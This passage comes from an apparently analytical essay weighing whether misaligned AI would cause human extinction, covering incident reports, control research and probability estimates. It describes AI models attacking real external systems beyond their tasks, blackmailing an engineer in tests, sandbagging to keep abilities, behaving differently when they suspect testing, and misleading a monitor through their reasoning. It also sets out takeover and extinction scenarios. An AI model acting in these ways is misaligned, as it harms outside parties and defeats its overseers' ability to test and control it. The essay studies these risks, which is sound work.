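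Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that the outside systems were part of a simulation. It now considers that belief biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in the results of only about 1% of its actions.

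Researchers then replayed parts of the transcript with small changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the internet was real made it acknowledge that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns after it.

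Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it took some action against the target about 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% when the target displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when an explicit instruction forbade it.

Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned and reckless but found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. This differs in important ways from the takeover stories in *Superintelligence* and Cotra's essay, in which an AI waits for its chance to pursue its own aims. But an AI that will harm others to complete an ordinary task can be dangerous even without a secret aim.

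The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic had reviewed. This rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to misbehave in the same situation, because most of the other runs probably didn't combine a working connection with such a hard task. To estimate that likelihood, Anthropic built three simulated scenarios. The first was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In the second, the model couldn't complete ordinary computing work without crossing a security boundary. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

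| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
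| Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat | not reported | not reported | 38% |

The first column probably overstates the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Even so, the models differ widely although all of them are large neural networks trained on data and feedback, which shows that this general method doesn't determine the result. The last row supports the finding that learning to cheat can lead to more serious misconduct.

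Anthropic also found part of the explanation for Mythos 5's poor results. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with tasks that rewarded accepting failure when no legitimate solution existed. It released the other version, mainly because employees found it more usable, and now regards this as a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. So a remedy was known, at least in an early form, but ordinary commercial considerations favored the version without it. This is some evidence about what happens by default, if "default" means the result of the effort companies actually make.

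### Repairing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best evidence that such remedies can work more generally. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

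To guard against cheating, the researchers never showed the agents the test questions, kept one test of each failure secret from them, and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the model treated with the top-ranked method did better on the secret test than the untreated model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of a separate set of conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

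Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

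This counts against the idea that present methods unavoidably produce misaligned behavior. With the right additional training, a model can lie and cheat less and still do its work. The result also suggests that safety research might speed up along with the rest of AI research, since the agents cost about $4 an hour.

But the experiment covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. "Deception" here means that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, which a scoring program can count. It doesn't include a plan to behave well until people stop watching. Training on a single test also didn't improve results on others, so the approach depends heavily on having several good tests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing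 the research aren't trying to sabotage it, because they could make mistakes that people don't notice.

### Tests that models can recognize

Models often write in their reasoning that someone may be testing them, and all of this evidence is harder to interpret if they behave differently when they think so. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it seemed to be a test. That pattern would make tests understate the danger. Tests would overstate it if models behaved as Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in the 2026 hacking exercise, where they did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

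The models can also be wrong about what a test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly conclude that it is in an alignment test, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of one stage of training, the model's reasoning about grading was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell whether the model believed it was being tested.

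In the 2025 tests by Apollo Research, GPT-5 also sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Hiding abilities from testers is one step in the pessimists' argument.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe.

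An aligned model and a deceptive one would both behave well in a test they recognized, so passing such a test is weak evidence of alignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, an aligned model passes 99% of the time, and a deceptive model that recognizes the test passes 95% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of deception only to 9.6%. If the test were so realistic that a deceptive model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass would lower that chance to 3.3%.

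### How each side reads the evidence

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that, as their theory predicts, models have learned to pursue high scores rather than what their developers wanted. Models do this even when they recognize that they are breaking the rules, and companies keep discovering it afterward. On this reading, safety training removes the failures people have noticed but leaves the underlying problem in place, and a more capable model would be better at hiding it.

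Someone who thinks present methods can be made safe enough can point out that the worst behavior came from impossible tasks, flawed training or scenarios that ruled out every good option. Models often stopped when clearly told to, newer ones mostly did better than Mythos 5, and inexpensive training reduced every failure in Chen and colleagues' study. Investigators found agents that were overly determined to finish a task, but no sign of a lasting plan against humanity.

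Present training methods clearly can produce misaligned behavior, and it happens often enough under pressure that companies should expect it. The claim that training produces a hidden, lasting hostility to human control by default has much less support, because the clearest failures were open attempts to complete a task or get a good score.

Some future results would favor one reading over the other:

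- **New situations:** Researchers could repair the known failures in a model, then test it in situations that played no part in the repairs. If misconduct there falls as much as it does in familiar tests, the training is changing the model's general tendencies. If it stays the same, or returns in a new form with each more capable model, the training is only covering up symptoms.
- **Causes:** According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate which motives lie behind serious incidents and how training produced them. If removing flawed tasks from training reliably removes the motive, developers have an ordinary engineering problem. If the same motive keeps appearing after very different kinds of training, that would support the view that it comes from capable goal-seeking in general.
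- **Hidden goals:** Researchers could deliberately train models with secret aims and see whether other researchers, who don't know which models have them, can find the aims from the models' internal workings. If they reliably can, a clean result for an ordinary model would mean much more than good behavior does. Finding an unintended, long-term aim of this kind in an ordinary model would be strong evidence for the pessimists.

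Even favorable results would leave the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares stress, because none of the tested systems is a superintelligence or had a realistic chance of taking over the world. If models behaved better over several generations, it would be more reasonable to expect the next one to behave well, but this would be weaker evidence about a model much more capable than the last one tested.

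## Whether losing control would mean extinction

If training produced an AI that wanted to take over the world, and it succeeded, people would lose control of their future, but they might not die. Several of the arguments described so far stop at loss of control. Cotra's argument ends in an AI takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that need not kill anyone. Arguing for extinction also requires showing that whatever was in control would leave nobody alive.

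Writers often merge loss of control with extinction. *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the blogger whom Harms answers, gives a 2.6% estimate that covers both, so readers can't tell how much of it is extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50% as the estimate of the risk of human extinction from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. The figure near 50% in his own 2023 breakdown was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only a 20% chance that most people would die in that time.

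Others do mean literal death. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Three different outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse. In an irreversible collapse, people permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization, although some may still be alive. None of these outcomes automatically leads to another. A plague that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million survivors, who might eventually rebuild. A peaceful handover of every important decision to AI could disempower humanity without killing anyone. Strong evidence for one outcome can therefore be weak evidence for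 another. If governments and companies steadily gave up decisions to AI, that would be good evidence of coming disempowerment but weak evidence that anyone would be killed.

Extinction is particularly hard to establish because people live all over the world, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who predicts it must explain why every group of survivors would die out. They don't estimate probabilities, and their formulas mostly restate the rules of probability. The paper is therefore more useful as a list of what an argument must prove than as evidence about what will happen.

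### Why an AI in control might kill everyone

Soares gives the basic case in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and has a use for more resources. It could burn living things as fuel. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. The resources elsewhere in space wouldn't protect anyone, because the AI could take those as well.

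Such an AI would also have a reason to see people as a threat, because they could build another superintelligence that might be strong enough to compete with it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also counts deaths from the takeover itself. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might kill a large part of the population to win or to stay in power, and earlier failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to change them in drastic ways they would consider as bad as death. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, but possible because training data is full of humans and an AI could end up with strange preferences about them.

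### Why it might spare them

Christiano replied to Soares that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He estimated that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth of its total resources by killing everyone. For the AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. Industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month.

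With so little at stake, even a weak preference about humans could decide whether they survive. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or helping aliens. He expects AI systems to form their preferences in a messy way too, and sees no good reason to be confident that they wouldn't care about people at all. But an AI could also have a weak preference for people to die.

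Yudkowsky criticizes a cruder version of this argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Being able to easily afford $77 doesn't give Arnault a reason to give it to any particular stranger.

This is right, but it doesn't refute Christiano. Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that don't care about people, and he accepts that one that did could easily keep everyone alive. Sparing people would take few resources, so a weak reason would be enough, but an AI would still need one. The disagreement is about whether it would have one.

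Soares thinks an AI probably wouldn't care even slightly about people, because he considers making it do so almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it might well care a little about something similar to humans, but it might then replace humans with an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. Christiano's argument doesn't require developers to succeed at alignment, though, because an AI could come to care slightly about people by accident.

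An AI might also keep people alive to trade with them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and an enormous power gap are "not enough to guarantee catastrophe". It starts with a world where people can punish the AI, then removes their protections one at a time. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rival AIs for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the worst case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

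Yudkowsky answers that economists have shown only that trading can be better for both sides than not trading. The stronger side can still gain more by taking what the other has. Horses went to glue factories after the car arrived, because their work no longer paid for their hay. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. If so, trade would protect people only as long as they could supply something the AI couldn't get more efficiently without them.

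An AI might also spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. It might eventually meet aliens who wanted humans to live, or suspect that it was in a simulation run by beings who reward AIs for treating defeated opponents kindly. Greenblatt and Christiano take such bargains seriously because even a tiny reward would be enough. But the bargains depend on the motives of beings nobody has met, so they are a poor basis for confidence in either direction.

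### What Soares and Christiano still disagreed about

Christiano thought people were most likely to die because of a war between AIs. Growing a few days faster hardly matters to a civilization as a whole, but it could decide which side wins, so each AI might sacrifice people to avoid falling behind. He thought the next most likely causes were a weak AI that needed threats or mass killing to take over, and an AI whose preferences conflicted with people's survival. He considered all of these more likely than Soares's scenario, in which a wholly indifferent AI kills people for their resources.

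Soares didn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He said the post was meant to establish only that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. The post mentions, but doesn't defend, the separate claim that AI will be that indifferent. He was not arguing with high confidence that people would get no future at all, and he accepted that an AI might save their brain states and sell them to aliens.

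Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The participant argued that warning of almost certain death when the real forecast is a loss of control would be like climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, saying that every plausible future he could see after such a takeover involved something he would call death.

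### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people alive on average. "Takeover" here means that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, other than through deals that they mostly honor. "Extinction" means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Greenblatt describes the notes containing these estimates as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

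The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight reason would be enough. The chance of both is 68% (0.85 × 0.80).

A slight reason to spare people might not be enough if the AIs were too impatient to accept a short delay, or if they were racing one another. They might also never get around to sparing them, just as people and organizations rarely get around to small, easy tasks unrelated to their other work. After allowing for AIs that care a good deal about people or don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. An active wish to kill or transform people adds about 4%, and the takeover itself about 5%, for a total of roughly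 25%.

In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people still die on average, which adds about a quarter of the population to the expected deaths and brings the total to about half. Those who survive might not have much of a life, because an AI that cared only very slightly about people could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Replacing the 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, lowers the 68% to 10% and makes extinction far more likely. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from a single number that no experiment has measured. Even one person's guess can change a lot, as when a commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then reduced it to about 20%.

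### What it would take to kill everyone

A team at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by examining three ways AI might cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its findings.

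| Method | What killing everyone would take | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | More than the world's 12,000 or so warheads, which would produce less ash than the dinosaurs' asteroid and couldn't irradiate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | A combination of designed pathogens that kills nearly everyone, spreads quickly worldwide, and is followed by attacks on isolated survivors | Possible, but the team couldn't tell how likely |
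| Changes to the climate | Secretly making a few hundred megatons of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, though it's unclear what AI would contribute |

A disease could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. If it killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, an attack would have to kill 99.99995% of people. But an AI could combine methods, for instance by launching nuclear weapons at the places a disease had missed.

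The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. Present systems appear to fall well short. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

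The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about AI, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND looked at the wrong stage. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also points out that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would use only these three methods.

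RAND's conclusion about intent also depends on the order of events. While people are still in charge, an AI would have to intend to kill everyone, because it would need to hide what it was doing and pursue the survivors. After a takeover, nobody could stop its factories from releasing the same gases as waste, so it could cause extinction without intending to. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against sudden, accidental extinction while people are in charge, but much weaker evidence about the slower side effects that worry Soares and Greenblatt. In both cases, the AI would need to be able to operate without human maintainers, which might keep some people alive until robots could replace them.

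### From a 90% claim about takeover to a claim about extinction

Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will take over and, for simplicity, assumes that AI can't cause extinction without a takeover. The table shows the resulting probability of extinction for different estimates of how likely a takeover is to cause it.

| Chance of extinction after a takeover | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|
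| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 25% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 22.5% |
| 10% | 9% |

A person who can't decide between these views should give them equal weight. Averaging 95% and 25% gives a 60% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, and a 54% chance of extinction overall. A 2% chance of extinction if there is no takeover would add only 0.2 percentage points.

MIRI's forecast of more than 90% therefore requires confidence that somebody builds superintelligence, that it takes over, and that it then kills everyone. If these three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 96.5%.

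If Greenblatt's figure is right, a 90% chance of takeover includes a 67.5% chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano finds this reassuring. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and Greenblatt doesn't think a moderate change in these estimates should affect what people do about AI.

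## How the probabilities are built and reported

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whose review Harms answers, puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, while MIRI's research leaders put extinction above 90% unless governments step in. Both largely agree that people would first have to build very capable AI, fail to align it, and fail to stop it before it could defeat them. The estimates are so far apart partly because disagreements about the probability of each step multiply, and partly because the two figures measure different things.

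### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates the chance that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considers make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. An existential catastrophe, as he defines it, drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill everyone.

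The forecaster Eli Lifland gave different numbers for the same premises in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each number in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
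| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

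Most of the gap comes from two rows. Carlsmith assigns only 40% to the premise about difficulty because developers might control a system's abilities and surroundings as well as its goals, and because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the AI deceives its testers. He also considers $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far less severe than humanity losing everything. Lifland's numbers in these two rows are about twice as high, which is enough to make the result nearly four times as high.

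Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the 5% estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but left the original six numbers in the report. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would be enough to produce that increase, so it doesn't require a dramatic change of mind.

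He also calls the estimate a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares answers a shorter version of the argument, which has three premises: building such systems becomes possible, making them safe is much harder than making dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and suspects that even this is too low.

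All of these results allow for the chance that nobody can build such AI by 2070. Dividing each result by the probability of the first premise gives the estimate for the case where someone can.

| | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 if such AI becomes possible by then |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | 5% | 8% |
| Lifland, six premises | 30% | 46% |
| Soares, three premises | 77% | 90% |

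The right-hand column is more useful now, because 65% looks low for the first premise given how far AI has advanced since 2021. It also shows why Soares had some optimism left, since he wrote that most of his hope of survival lay in having more time than he expected.

### How Bentham's Bulldog reaches 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent a disaster. Harms restated them in conversation with the blogger, who accepted the wording. Each probability is the chance that one of them works if everything above it in the table has failed.

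| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Training on human feedback makes nearly all such AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers invent other methods that work, and developers use them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch dangerous AI in the act, shut it down and ban it until they have solved alignment | 60% | 40% |
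| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Disaster requires all five to fail, and the chance of that is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

"Disaster" here covers both extinction and loss of control. The estimate has almost no time limit, since Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that "never" in the first row extends to the very distant future. The 2.6% also excludes deliberate misuse of AI, to which the blogger gives another 8%, so it is only about a quarter of the blogger's estimate of the whole danger from AI.

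### The multiple-stage fallacy

Harms objects that this calculation commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which has three parts:

1. People don't change their minds enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened.
2. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

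A forecast by the statistician Nate Silver is a standard example. In 2015 he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%. But a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances in the later ones should rise well above 50%.

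Harms finds the same mistake in the two rows about alignment. The row about other methods applies only if ordinary training has already failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there include shaping an AI's drives by reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are much the same methods already assumed to have failed. The blogger also hopes to catch a scheming AI by reading its reasoning, but Harms points out that catching it doesn't align it. If the discovery frightens people into stopping, that outcome belongs in the row about shutting AI down.

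Harms suggests merging the two 70% rows, which together give alignment a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91). Merging them doesn't change the result, but someone comfortable with entering 70% in each row might hesitate to enter 91% in a single row.

Harms uses a hypothetical to show that stages can also mislead in the other direction. Someone divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Every number sounds optimistic, but together they imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century.

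The missing routes Harms lists include misuse, gradual disempowerment, and a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage even though most other AI systems are aligned. Misuse is a poor example because Bentham's Bulldog estimates it separately. The rogue AI is a better example because, if one misaligned system could do this, the row about training has to mean that practically every powerful AI turns out safe, and 70% is a bold estimate for that.

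### Taking out the chance that people stop

Harms complains about people who answer the book by saying that humanity might stop. The same complaint applies to this calculation, because the chance that people never build dangerous AI includes the chance of a global ban. Harms writes that pessimists of this kind "predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

Two of the five rows depend on people avoiding or halting the technology: the one in which they never build it, and the one in which a near miss leads them to shut it down and ban it. Without those rows, the calculation is

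0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

This is Bentham's Bulldog's implied chance of disaster if people build AI that could seize power and they carry on despite every warning. It holds only if the other three numbers would stay the same in that world. It is the fairer figure to compare with the book's claim, although it covers disempowerment as well as death.

The correction nearly triples the estimate, but 7.2% is still far below the near-certainty implied by the book's "everyone dies". So the possibility of stopping explains little of this disagreement. The two rows about alignment explain nearly all the rest. If Bentham's Bulldog gave each a 95% chance of failing, the estimate would rise from 7.2% to 72%.

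For someone deciding how worried to be, the original 2.6% is still the right kind of number, because people really might stop.

### When multiplying is the right method

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge of committing the fallacy, and replied that each probability is already conditional on the failure of the others and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Carlsmith similarly argues that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that a forecaster who guesses the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many.

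A takeover by misaligned AI requires that somebody build the AI, that it be misaligned, and that people fail to stop it. Naming a fallacy doesn't make any of these conditions unnecessary. The number of stages also can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates, because both used the same six. Carlsmith got about 5% with either three premises or six, but this is weak evidence that the number of stages doesn't matter, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

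The charge does show that the probabilities need to be checked for hidden dependence on one another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is very hard, in which case any given method fails 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that it is fairly easy, in which case any given method fails 5% of the time. Ordinary training then fails about 30% of the time, as Bentham's Bulldog estimates. But its failure would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, so other methods would then fail about 80% of the time rather than 30%. Using 80% raises the 2.6% to about 7%, and the 7.2% to about 19%. The more the later methods differ from the ones that failed, the closer their true failure rate is to 30%.

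Reluctance to give extreme probabilities affects the result more when an argument has more premises. Someone who never goes above 90% for any premise can't get above 53% for six premises together, however strong the evidence. To reach 90%, the six would have to average about 98%. That isn't unreasonable in itself, since most people are more than 98% sure of many things.

Forecasters also disagree about whether catastrophe or avoiding it requires many conditions to hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold for catastrophe, and Soares's disjunctive, because any one of several conditions would be enough.

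Lifland argues that Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask whether one particular AI would disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody ever deploys such an AI. Many AI systems are more dangerous than one, unless they would all succeed or fail together. Carlsmith accepts that reaching a state with no such deployments is necessary, but thinks that forecasting good futures in general would involve too many other issues, including misuse and dangers unrelated to AI.

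### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from survival. They take a simple argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and list four ways in which it could fail:

- **Technical plateau:** Building such powerful AI proves too hard. Recent progress, and the money and talent going into AI, count against this.
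- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country could gain by carrying on.
- **Alignment:** The AI's own goals keep it from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, and people's efforts to control AI, could bring its goals into conflict with theirs.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up over time.

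The three philosophers say that this approach requires optimists to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticizing stories of disaster. To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Bentham's Bulldog multiplies probabilities in the same way, so the first and third parts of the multiple-stage fallacy could affect the philosophers' estimate too.

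Cappelen and colleagues show how much the result depends on the inputs. Someone who gives every story a 10% chance gets a 66% chance of destruction. That falls to 6.25% if each story gets 50%, and to 0.01% if each gets 90%. Someone with most faith in alignment, who gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, gets a 21.6% chance of destruction. Someone with most faith in a ban, who gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the same order, gets 48%.

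These probabilities belong to invented characters and aren't measurements. Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that even with an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, keeping the total risk below 5% would require a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. They consider this quite a strong commitment, but Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of success at 91% for alignment alone. The argument therefore depends on good reasons to doubt alignment, not just on multiplying probabilities.

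Their "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI governing people who still have a good deal of freedom in their own lives. The time frame is a few thousand years, so their 5% is hardly comparable to Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

Several philosophers replied in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that conflicting goals don't lead to destruction by themselves, since nation-states have had them for centuries without wiping one another out. Like Thorstad, Svarc adds that an AI could seek power in moderation. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, which may not be true of people and superintelligence. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely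 to succeed. That makes their position easier to defend, but the paper then gives little support to a high estimate.

Kate Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau might not prevent extinction. Weaker AI spread throughout the economy, government and the military could gradually make them fragile, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis, until a shock made them collapse together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI can cause extinction over hundreds of years, it is already "extremely powerful" by their definition. This reply keeps their list consistent but makes a plateau harder to reach, so anyone who accepts it should give the plateau story a lower probability.

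Leonard Dung points out that the list may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might restrain one another even if people couldn't control any of them. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, so Dung proposes using survival stories for an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's would provide a lower bound, because they leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

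This is a sensible check, but the bounds are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them. A survival calculation that overestimates the chance that alignment works can produce an "upper bound" far below the real risk. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% can't safely be treated as an upper or a lower bound, because the blogger may have left out routes to survival as well as routes to disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, which would probably include the real one. But the party list draws on experience of many parties, and nobody has yet seen humanity survive superintelligence.

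They are also willing to add Dung's story to their list. In a simple model, each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there were many AIs, about half would be on humanity's side, and bargaining might secure people half the resources. If there were only one, humanity would have a 50% chance of losing everything. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and if their training was similar, they could all be misaligned.

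### What the surveys asked

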